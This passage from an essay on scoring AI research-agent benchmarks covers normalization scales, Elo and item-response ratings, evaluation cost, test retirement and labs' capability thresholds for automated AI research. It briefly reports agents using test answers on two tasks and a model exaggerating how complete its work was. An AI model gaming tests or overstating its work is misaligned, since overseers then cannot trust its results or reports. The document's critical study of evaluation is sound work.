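Very strong starter code causes a different problem by putting L and U close together. On the forgetting task in ResearchGym, the published method beat the supplied baseline by only 1.26 points, while the GPT-5 runs finished 56 points below the baseline on average. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and the published method is 1, those runs would score −44, and that one task would largely determine any average across tasks.

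Dividing the agent's result by the published one, as Garikaparthi and colleagues do, avoids this and gives about 0.35. Zou and colleagues avoid it by counting any loss as zero, but then an agent that ruins a good baseline gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged. They also divide by the metric's full range, so an agent that matched the award-winning method on the forgetting task would score only 0.013.

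### Choosing a zero without starter code

A benchmark that withholds starter code has no obvious zero for its scores, so its designer has to choose one. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) sets zero at the result of a trivial policy, such as random guessing or a default recipe, and fixes that value when the task is built. The upper reference point is the best result known to be attainable.

The upper reference point can also come from ordinary people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, had ten members of the public try each one. It ranks those who completed a level by how few actions they needed and uses someone near the middle as the standard for AI systems. This keeps one exceptional player from setting the standard. But the ranking leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the standard for a hard level may come from quite a good player.

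Lupidi and colleagues set zero at the worst valid result that any agent got on the task. This requires no extra work and guarantees that no score in the original tests is negative. However, zero then depends on which agents were tested. If a new agent does worse than all the others, every earlier agent's score changes.

The formula sets its zero at the worst observed run. It could have used a fixed zero instead, since the file for the SVAMP task already contains an estimated worst score of 0 and an optimal score of 1.

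### The march of nines

The AIRS-Bench score also changes the scale between the two reference points. Lupidi and colleagues wanted an improvement from 99% to 99.9% to count as much as one from 90% to 99%, because each removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. They call this the "march of nines", a phrase popularized by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

To get this property, they first measure how far a result s is from the optimum, d = |s − s_opt|. For accuracy the optimum is 1, so d is the error rate. They then transform the result into

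φ(s) = −log₁₀ d.

An accuracy of 90% becomes 1, 99% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. Finally, they normalize φ between the worst run and the published best. Because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the whole calculation simplifies to

score = log(d_worst / d_agent) / log(d_worst / d_best).

The score uses the worst run's error as a baseline and compares how many times smaller the agent's error is with how many times smaller the published best error is. The base of the logarithm cancels out.

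On the task of classifying sentence pairs from SICK, for example, the best published result is 90.5%, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that their agent reached 93.33%, with a normalized score of 1.16. They don't report the worst run, but these numbers imply that it got about 14.5%, an error rate of about 85.5%. The best published result cut this error rate by a factor of 9, to 9.5%, and the agent cut it by a factor of 12.8, to 6.67%. The score is log 12.8 / log 9, or 1.16.

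On a linear scale with the same reference points, the agent would score (93.33 − 14.5) / (90.5 − 14.5), or 1.04. The agent made 30% fewer errors than the published method, an improvement that can look large or small depending on the scale.

The worst run's 14.5% is well below what random guessing among three answers would get. About 14.5% of the pairs in SICK are contradictions, so the worst run probably answered "contradiction" every time. The zero point for every agent's score depends on how this one agent happened to fail. If the worst run had got 50% instead, the winning agent's score would rise from 1.16 to 1.21, while an agent with 80% accuracy would fall from 0.66 to 0.55. A better worst run shortens the distance between 0 and 1, so scores above 1 rise and other scores below 1 fall.

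The choice between a logarithmic and a linear scale matters most on tasks that are nearly saturated, and has little effect when no score is close to the optimum. For example, on the ELI5 task of writing long answers, the best published score is 0.269 out of a possible 1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent scored 0.2523, which converts to 0.93 on the logarithmic scale and 0.94 on a linear one.

### A perfect result scores infinity

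If an agent makes no errors, d is 0 and its logarithm is infinite. This happened on two tasks, WSC and FinQA, in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' tests, though in both cases the agent had used the test answers.

One perfect run on FinQA makes the task's average normalized score infinite, along with any average over all 20 tasks that includes it. The table lists four FinQA runs with a mean accuracy of 67.1%, so the other three must have averaged about 56%, far below the published best of 78%.

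The easiest fix is to cap the accuracy used to calculate the score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which compares AI models on a similar logarithmic scale, treats any accuracy above 99.5% as 99.5%. A perfect run on WSC would score about 1.7 on the AIRS-Bench scale with that cap, and about 2.3 with a cap of 99.9%. The data give no reason to prefer either cap, so the designer would be choosing how much a perfect run is worth.

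### One question can matter too much

Scores just short of perfect are finite but unstable. WSC is the clearest case because its test has only 104 questions. (A ten-run average of 0.7577 in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' table fits this number, since it is 788 out of 1,040.)

The table gives 98 correct answers a score of 0.852, which implies that the worst run got about 38 right. This is what a program would get by always choosing the rarer of the two possible answers. With these reference points, the scores are as follows:

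| Correct answers out of 104 | AIRS-Bench score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 66 (always choosing the commoner answer) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 78 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 100 (the published best) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 102 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| 103 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| 104 | Infinite | 1.06 |

On questions about pronouns, going from 77 correct answers to 78 adds 0.013 to the AIRS-Bench score, while going from 102 to 103 adds 0.25, about 18 times as much. The second gain would raise an agent's average over all 20 tasks by 0.012. For comparison, using a language model to choose between candidate programs raised the average by 0.027 in *AI Research Preference Models*.

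The march of nines is sound in principle, because an agent that makes one error where another makes two has halved the error rate, at least on this test. But 104 questions are far too few to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99%, and the logarithm gives the most weight to the part of the scale where the measurement is least precise relative to the remaining errors. This would hardly be a problem on a test with 100,000 questions.

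### One disastrous run squeezes all the others

Accuracy can't be worse than 0%, but an error in physical units has no upper limit. In one QM9 task, agents predict the free energy of molecules. The best published result has an average error of 7.53 thousandths of an electronvolt. In its best run, a tree-search agent built on o3 had an error of 17.6, more than twice as large, and still scored 0.97.

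The worst run is responsible. The scores in the table imply that its error was around 10 trillion, presumably because of a bug. From that distance, 17.6 and 7.53 look almost the same. The effect is easy to see by changing the worst run and leaving everything else alone:

| Error of the worst run | Score for an error of 17.6 | Score for an error of 5.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
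| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 1.01 |

The last column shows the result of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent, which cut the published error by 26%. This was one of the agent's most impressive clean wins, but it raises the score by only 0.01. The ten o3 runs had an average score of 0.70, even though their average error was about 33,900, some 4,500 times the published best.

The result is even stranger on the task of forecasting visits to web pages, where Hambardzumyan and colleagues' best run had an error of 472 billion, against a published best of 0.622. That run scored 0.19 because the worst run's error was several hundred times larger. On SVAMP, agents that solved 42.5% of the problems on average also scored about 0.19, though it is hard to see how the two performances are equally good.

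A trivial policy's result would be a much better zero for tasks like these. If zero is set by a program that predicts the same average value for every molecule, one buggy run can't change the scores of other runs. An agent that did worse than the trivial policy would get a negative score, which the designer could report or count as zero.

### Linear scores

Lupidi and colleagues also report a linear version of their scores, in which each point of accuracy or unit of error counts the same. They describe it as simple and easy to interpret, but less meaningful near the optimum. The linear version gives perfect results a finite score and reduces the effect of single WSC questions on the score.

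A linear score is even less useful when the worst run is disastrous. If the worst error on the free energy task is 10 trillion, an error of 33,900 gets a linear score of 0.999999997. Any sensible program then gets nearly full marks, so the score measures little more than whether the agent submitted a valid file.

Something similar probably happened in the February tests. On the linear scale, the five molecule tasks are the easiest. The average scores on the top three (0.60 to 0.68) are close to the share of all runs that were valid. The average score for web traffic rises from 0.07 to 0.37 when the scale changes from logarithmic to linear. SICK classification, the easiest task on the logarithmic scale, drops to sixth.

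The scale also changes how much better the tree search scaffold appears to be than ReAct. On the five tasks that are easiest on the logarithmic scale, tree search scored 0.67 and ReAct 0.41. On the five that are easiest on the linear scale, they scored 0.80 and 0.79. Part of the change in the gap arises because changing the scale also changes which five tasks are easiest.

On a single task, neither version can change which of two runs did better, because both transformations preserve order. They can change the winner only when somebody averages over several runs or tasks. Suppose that two tasks each have a worst run of 0% and a published best of 90%:

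| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the two tasks | 99% and 50% | 80% and 80% |
| Average linear score | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Average logarithmic score | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Tasks won | 1 | 1 |

Agent B scores higher on the linear scale, agent A scores much higher on the logarithmic scale, and they tie if only wins are counted. Each result is correct given its assumption about what a point of accuracy is worth. Agent A suits someone who wants an occasional record-breaking result, while agent B suits someone who needs dependable work.

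### A scale that can't go to infinity

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, use a curved scale with a fixed top. Their benchmark has 140 tasks, each of which supplies at least three strong human methods with complete code. The worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. If the metric has a limit, such as 100% accuracy, the score is

((x − L) / (B − L))^γ,

where L is the result of the worst supplied method and B is the limit. The exponent γ is set so that the best supplied method gets exactly 0.5, and a perfect result gets 1. If the metric has no limit, they use an S-shaped curve on which an agent that improves on the worst method by twice as much as the best one does gets 0.8.

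This removes the infinities, and it solves the problem of the disastrous run because the zero comes from a known method, but small tests are still a problem. With the same reference points for WSC as before, 102 correct answers would score 0.71, 103 would score 0.84 and 104 would score 1. A result of 78 correct answers would score 0.004, so the scale would barely distinguish between weak agents. That may be acceptable for MLS-Bench, where every agent starts with good code, but the scale would be a poor choice for agents that start from nothing.

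Lyu and colleagues also test each method in several settings and combine the results with a geometric mean. An agent that scores 0.9 in one setting and 0.1 in another gets 0.3, where an arithmetic mean would give 0.5. They chose the geometric mean so that a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing well in another. This is another value judgment that readers can't see in a single average score.

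An agent that matches the best human result scores 1 on AIRS-Bench, 0.5 on MLS-Bench and 0 on NatureBench, which makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare.

### Ranks and ratings

Another approach is to ignore the size of the differences and use only the order. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do this on Kaggle tasks with the percentile rank,

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place. An agent that would have come 101st out of 1,001 gets 90. No bug can produce an infinite score, and a perfect result is just first place.

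Percentile ranks are useful only if the other competitors are a sensible yardstick. They also require a leaderboard with many human entries. Kaggle has these, but AIRS-Bench has only one published result per task. *InnoGym* (2025) rejects ranks because it measures how far an agent improves on the best known solution, which a rank can't show. Three of its tasks came from optimization contests that scored entrants by rank, so it had to convert those rankings into absolute scores.

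Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the results of head-to-head comparisons. In Lupidi and colleagues' version, each comparison of two agents on a task is a game, and the agent with the better result wins. If both fail to submit anything valid or get the same result, the game is a draw. The published best results take part as an extra player. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then gives each agent a skill θ such that

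P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_b − θ_a)).

The final step rescales the skills so that the average rating is 1000 and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Ratings of this kind don't need a lower reference point or a decision about whether to take logarithms, because transformations that preserve order don't change the winner of a game. Zou and colleagues report a simple win rate alongside their normalized score for the same reason. On the free energy task, the run with an error of 10 trillion would lose its games and have no other effect.

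The ranking at the top of AIRS-Bench depends on the measure. Tree search with o3-mini had the highest Elo rating (1146) but the third-highest average score (0.391, against 0.402 and 0.400 for the two gpt-oss models). The differences are small enough that the three agents may well be equally good.

Elo ratings count a narrow win as much as a wide one. The average rating is always 1000, so adding a few very weak agents raises the ratings of the others. The model also assumes that each agent has a single level of skill. If three agents finish in the order ABC on one task, BCA on another and CAB on a third, then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two and C beats A on two, but all three get the same rating.

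Ratings can also be infinite. If one player wins every game, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite estimate of that player's skill, because a higher skill always fits the results slightly better. The published results had a finite rating in February only because agents sometimes beat them. Researchers can prevent infinite ratings by adding a mild assumption that extreme skills are unlikely, which serves the same purpose as capping accuracy at 99.5%.

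### Item-response models

Item-response models estimate the ability of each system and the difficulty of each test at the same time. They come from educational testing, where students often take different exams. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which the probability that system m completes task t is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_m − β_t))),

where θ_m is the system's ability and β_t is the task's difficulty. A system has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and two systems can be compared even if they never attempted the same tasks, as long as other systems link them.

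The logistic model that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks is closely related but has an extra parameter for how steeply scores rise. It is also used to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to track AI models.

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so someone has to choose the reference points. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model that scores 170 is therefore as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it isn't 13% better than GPT-5 in any useful sense.

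The most important assumption is that one number can describe a system's ability, and Ho and colleagues looked for cases where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well, but it could mislead someone choosing a model for one kind of work.

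The choice of which results to include also affects the score. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of effort, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the highest. This is reasonable for estimating what a model can do at its best, but a model that people have tested in more ways has more chances to get a lucky score. *Messier* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to a large collection of agent results, keeps only the most successful scaffold for each model and benchmark. Its estimates therefore describe models with a good scaffold and can't be used to compare scaffolds.

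*Messier* found that its ranking largely agreed with the Epoch Capabilities Index for the 74 models that appear in both. *Frontier Lag* uses the Epoch index to audit academic papers about AI. When it switched to an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which was possible for 55% of the papers, two of its main results kept the same direction. Such agreement is reassuring, but indices that draw on many of the same benchmarks tend to share the same mistakes.

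Fitting such a model to AIRS-Bench would be difficult because the benchmark has only 20 tasks, and nearly all the February agents scored close to zero on the hardest of them. The fitted model could show that these tasks were beyond the agents' ability, but not how far beyond. Ho and colleagues have the same problem with the newest benchmarks. They think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models have done well on them.

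No choice of scale can recover a difference that the raw results don't contain. If two agents both answer all 104 WSC questions correctly, or both fail every coding challenge, those tasks give them equal scores on every scale described here. Item-response models combine results from many tests, so they can separate such agents if other tests show a difference. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. Their scale can separate the two only if both have also taken easier tests on which GPT-2 did better.

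## How should a designer balance these choices?

A designer has to make the important decisions before running any agents, because no scoring rule can make a benchmark useful if its tasks are all too easy or too hard. A benchmark without starter code tests more of what researchers do, but providing the code lets the designer measure a narrower ability more precisely. Harder tasks will take longer to saturate, but they may provide no information about today's agents.

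### What one evaluation costs

Testing one agent on AIRS-Bench, with ten runs on each of the 20 tasks, takes up to 4,800 GPU-hours, or 200 days on a single GPU. If an H200 GPU rents for $3 an hour, that costs up to $14,400. A frontier model that used $100 worth of tokens per run would add $20,000.

Lupidi and colleagues mention this expense as a reason why researchers struggle to get statistically significant results. The obvious way to save money is to run each task fewer times. To see what this does to precision, take an agent like tree search with gpt-oss-120b, which made a valid submission 80% of the time and averaged 0.5 when it did. Suppose that its valid scores on a task typically vary by 0.15 between runs. Since a failure counts as zero, the variance of one run is roughly

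0.8 × 0.15² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.018 + 0.040 = 0.058.

To be statistically significant, a gap between two such agents has to exceed the figure in the last column:

| Runs per task | GPU-hours per agent | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,800 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 480 | 0.15 |

Three runs per task would still be enough to show that GPT-4o did better with tree search (0.31) than with ReAct (0.18), but one run would not. Even ten runs are far too few to separate February's best agent (0.402) from the third best (0.391). A 50% chance of detecting that gap would require about 180 runs per task, or 88,000 GPU-hours per agent.

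Nearly 70% of the variance in this example comes from failed runs. If starter code prevented all the failures and changed nothing else, four runs per task would be as precise as ten. But starter code may also make agents more alike. Here it reduces the standard deviation between runs by 38%, so if it shrank the gap between two agents' scores by more than that, the benchmark would be worse at telling them apart.

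The same 200 runs can also cover more tasks. Suppose one agent's true lead over another varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate of its average lead across all tasks of this kind then has a standard error of 0.051 with 20 tasks and ten runs each, 0.040 with 40 tasks and five runs each, and 0.031 with 100 tasks and two runs each. If computing were the only expense, a designer should nearly always prefer more tasks to more runs per task. But somebody has to build and check every extra task, which is probably why research benchmarks tend to have few tasks.

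A limited budget can leave a research question unanswered. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite its own code for eight days, then tested the results on four other benchmarks, with ten runs per task on one and three on the rest. They also wanted to know whether an improved agent was better than a human-designed one at making further improvements, but they couldn't tell, partly because more runs would have cost too much.

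One approach worth copying gave each agent a fixed dollar budget per task, which had to cover both the language model and the computing. A time limit alone lets one agent spend far more than another on tokens.

### With code, without it and in between

Running the same tasks with and without starter code is the most direct way to measure its effect. On AIRS-Bench this would double the compute to 9,600 GPU-hours per agent, and it would measure the effect on an agent's average score to within about 0.05. It is harder to tell whether starter code changes which of two agents is better, because that requires comparing two uncertain effects. Testing both agents would take 19,200 GPU-hours and would measure the difference between the effects to within about 0.07.

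A designer without enough compute for this could try it on five tasks. That would reduce the compute to 2,400 GPU-hours per agent but widen the margin to 0.09, which is small enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one. It would still be better than guessing at the effect by comparing different benchmarks, as people do now.

Removing code in stages, as Kim and colleagues did with functions from published papers, shows where an agent gets stuck. For the SVAMP word problems, the stages might be:

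1. an empty folder;
2. a script that writes 300 meaningless answers in the right format;
3. a script that also loads the data and sets some aside for validation;
4. a weak model that works;
5. a strong model that works.

An agent that fails at stage 1 but does well at stage 2 has trouble with file formats. One that improves only at stage 5 probably can't find a good method. But running five versions of every AIRS-Bench task would take 24,000 GPU-hours per agent, and somebody would have to write the code for each stage and make sure it didn't reveal too much. Running five versions of only five tasks would take 6,000 GPU-hours.

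Reporting valid submissions separately from quality takes no extra work, since every benchmark has to record failures anyway. Lupidi and colleagues could add the average of the valid scores on each task to their reported figures, so that readers don't have to estimate it. The designer should still choose the main measure before seeing any results, because otherwise it's tempting to emphasize whichever measure makes a favourite agent look best.

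### Keeping the tasks useful

Mixing easy and hard tasks protects a benchmark against both floor and ceiling effects, but it wastes some computing. In February, an agent given ten full-length runs per task could use 1,200 GPU-hours on the five hardest AIRS-Bench tasks, where the average score was 0.02.

A designer could waste less compute by running every task twice, then spending the rest of the budget on tasks where the results are informative. The first round would take 960 GPU-hours. But an agent that succeeds on a task one time in ten would fail both first-round runs 81% of the time, so the designer would usually drop a task that the agent can occasionally do. This hardly affects a ranking by average score, but it could be a serious mistake in a safety test.

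Designers should also report how many tasks in every benchmark are at the ceiling and how many are at the floor. This takes no extra work and would have made the Kaggle results of Hambardzumyan and colleagues much easier to interpret, since two-thirds of their tasks had almost no room for improvement. For tasks with no known ceiling, such as writing long answers for ELI5, designers can instead report how many agents have beaten the best published result.

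Tasks at the ceiling eventually need replacing. Esposito and Zhang argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves, because a useful new task has to be about as hard as the best systems can manage, and few people can write one. They assume rather than show that the cost rises at an increasing rate, and some of their supporting data come from micro1, a company that sells expert labour. The assumption is still plausible, because a task that takes an expert a week to solve usually takes more than a week to design and check.

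They also argue that benchmark makers will invest too little in replacements, because a maker pays the full cost of a good test but gets only part of the benefit when everyone else can use the results. They propose public funding, tasks that stay private while in use, and procedures that are open to everyone. But outsiders can't find faulty tests they aren't allowed to see. Publishing each task when it is retired would at least let them check it afterwards.

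New tasks also break comparisons with old scores. The usual solution is to keep some of the old tasks and run a few old agents on the new ones. Replacing half of AIRS-Bench and rerunning three old agents would take 7,200 GPU-hours. A cheaper precaution is to label changes clearly, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it added a note to the system card for its model GPT-6 Astra saying that some of the alignment tests had changed. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

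Updating a reference result takes much less work than replacing a task. AIRS-Bench could replace its 2020 target for WinoGrande without running any agents. Every normalized score on that task would change, but anyone with the raw results could recalculate the old scores against the new target.

### Deciding when to retire a test

A rule made in advance for when to retire a test prevents a developer from dropping one because the results have become embarrassing, or keeping an easy one because they are flattering. Akhtar and colleagues want their work to provide criteria for retiring benchmarks, and their saturation index suits this purpose in one respect, because two people with the same leaderboard will calculate the same value.

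A retirement rule has to fix the settings as well as the cut-off, because people applying it will agree only if they use the same settings. It also needs a condition on the scores, so that a cluster of weak systems doesn't trigger it. For example, a designer might retire a benchmark from model comparisons when the default index has been above 0.9 for six months and the best system is within three points of the estimated ceiling.

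The rule should allow time to build a successor. Esposito and Zhang note that systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, the harder replacement for GLUE, within 18 months of its release. If a replacement takes a year to build, work on it has to begin long before the old test reaches the cut-off.

### Matching the design to the purpose

A benchmark that does one job well may do another badly:

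| Purpose | Starter code | Difficulty | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | The same for every model | Close to current ability | Average over many tasks, with its margin of error |
| Tracking progress | The same every year | From easy to far beyond current ability | Scores on a common scale, with some tasks kept from year to year |
| Finding what agents can do at best | Available, but agents may discard it | Very hard, with no low ceiling | Best result, with the number and length of attempts |
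| Ruling out a dangerous capability | Everything that a real user would have | Easy enough that a dangerous model would pass | Highest success rate that fits the results |

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is a good example of a test for the third purpose. It covers 153 autonomous runs with 18 models on a version of the contest to train a small language model efficiently, and ranks each model by its best (lowest) valid result. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Grok 4.5 reached 3,120.

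The leaderboard also gives each result as a percentage "closed", which is 82% for Fable 5, 54% for Opus 5 and 25% for Grok 4.5. These percentages fit a scale where 3,290 is 0% and 2,600 is 100%. Fable 5's raw result is only 13% lower than Grok 4.5's, but its percentage is more than three times as high, so the reference points again strongly affect how big the gap looks.

The time limit mattered even more. Fable 5 had apparently reached 3,010, or about 41% on this scale, after 24 hours, but its final result came from a run that lasted 8.7 days. A one-day limit would therefore have missed half of what the model could do.

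### When a laboratory's own tests saturate

Ruling out a dangerous capability is the hardest of the four jobs, and the one where a mistake has the most serious consequences. AI developers test whether their models could automate AI research because such automation might make progress too fast for anyone to manage safely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes two ways to cross the company's threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI progress to speed up dramatically, probably because of automated research. To identify such a speedup, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and checks whether it can attribute that doubling to AI.

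Anthropic used to rely partly on automated research tasks. By September, its models had beaten the highest human baselines on many of them. The company described its "most concrete task-based evaluations" as saturated, stopped giving them much weight and didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.1 card refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.6 card for a description of the tasks and doesn't say whether their scores were speed-ups over supplied code.

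A model could beat the best human on a speed-up task and still have plenty of room to improve. Designers could no longer use that task to argue that models are worse than people, but it might still show which of two models is better, and they would lose that information by dropping it.

Speed-up tasks have remained useful. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT contest and information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

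### The evidence that replaced them

Anthropic now relies on several other kinds of evidence, none of which is as easy for outsiders to check as a benchmark score.

The most important evidence is the experience of Anthropic's own staff in working with the model. They found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and repeated actions that weren't working. These observations are relevant because the question is whether the model could replace the people who made them. But staff impressions are hard to calibrate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

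Another source is CoBench, an internal test built from problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. The model gets a copy of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from just before the engineers solved the problem, and has to find the cause. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence that the model can't replace them.

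This is a sensible way to rule out a capability, because it tests whether a model can do what a dangerous one could. Still, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have done shorter investigations. It doubts that this changed the score much, but a test meant to rule out a capability shouldn't depend on how long a model investigates. The 85% bar is also a matter of judgment.

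Anthropic also tracks a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Claude Mythos 5. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1, 158.2 to 169.0, includes the estimates for both other models. The index is useful for spotting a large change in the trend over several releases, but it can't establish whether one new model has crossed a threshold.

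Anthropic measures the speed of its own research, but it keeps many of these indicators secret and admits that they lag behind events. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

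So Anthropic's threshold of 2 is well within the range of uncertainty. The wording also matters, because METR tentatively attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, just short of a doubling attributable to AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

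Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but it means outsiders can't see most of the better evidence that has replaced saturated tests, which they could understand.

### What a low score and a perfect score leave open

If a model fails all ten attempts at a research project that starts from an empty folder, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. A model that succeeds one time in ten could do a great deal of research in a laboratory that can run thousands of copies.

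The attempts may also have failed for reasons that wouldn't apply in practice. A model working inside an AI company would start from the company's own code, not an empty folder. Withholding starter code therefore makes a test harder, but also makes it a less cautious way to rule out a capability.

A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would be unlikely to get one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can automate research, and that a model without this ability would always fail the test. If the test is so hard that a capable model would also fail it 90% of the time, a failure lowers the 20% only to 18%. If a capable model would fail just 5% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 1%.

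The same condition applies to any conclusion that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) places all three models in that family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion is more credible if a model above the threshold would have done visibly better on the tests used to reach it.

At the other end of the scale, a saturated test can't distinguish a model that has barely crossed a threshold from one that is far beyond it, because a perfect score sets only a lower bound on ability. A model that passes 99% of tasks of a certain kind has a 68% chance of passing all 38 in a test, and a model that passes 99.9% has a 96% chance, so both would often get a perfect score. But if a long project required 200 such tasks in a row with no chance to repair mistakes, the first model would complete it 13% of the time and the second 82%.

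METR had a similar problem before any model reached a perfect score. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It still made mistakes, but METR could not establish a limit and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Relying partly on trends and on information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used its own tests as a supplement.

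Another of Anthropic's safety tests shows the problem with reaching a test's ceiling without a rule in place. In a simulated influence campaign, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk from manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Both are good reasons for doubt. But if a low score would have counted as evidence of safety and a high score is treated as inconclusive, the test can only make a model look safer.

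In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biology tests. He agrees that the latest model hasn't crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have changed the decision. To answer credibly, a laboratory has to name that score before it runs the test.
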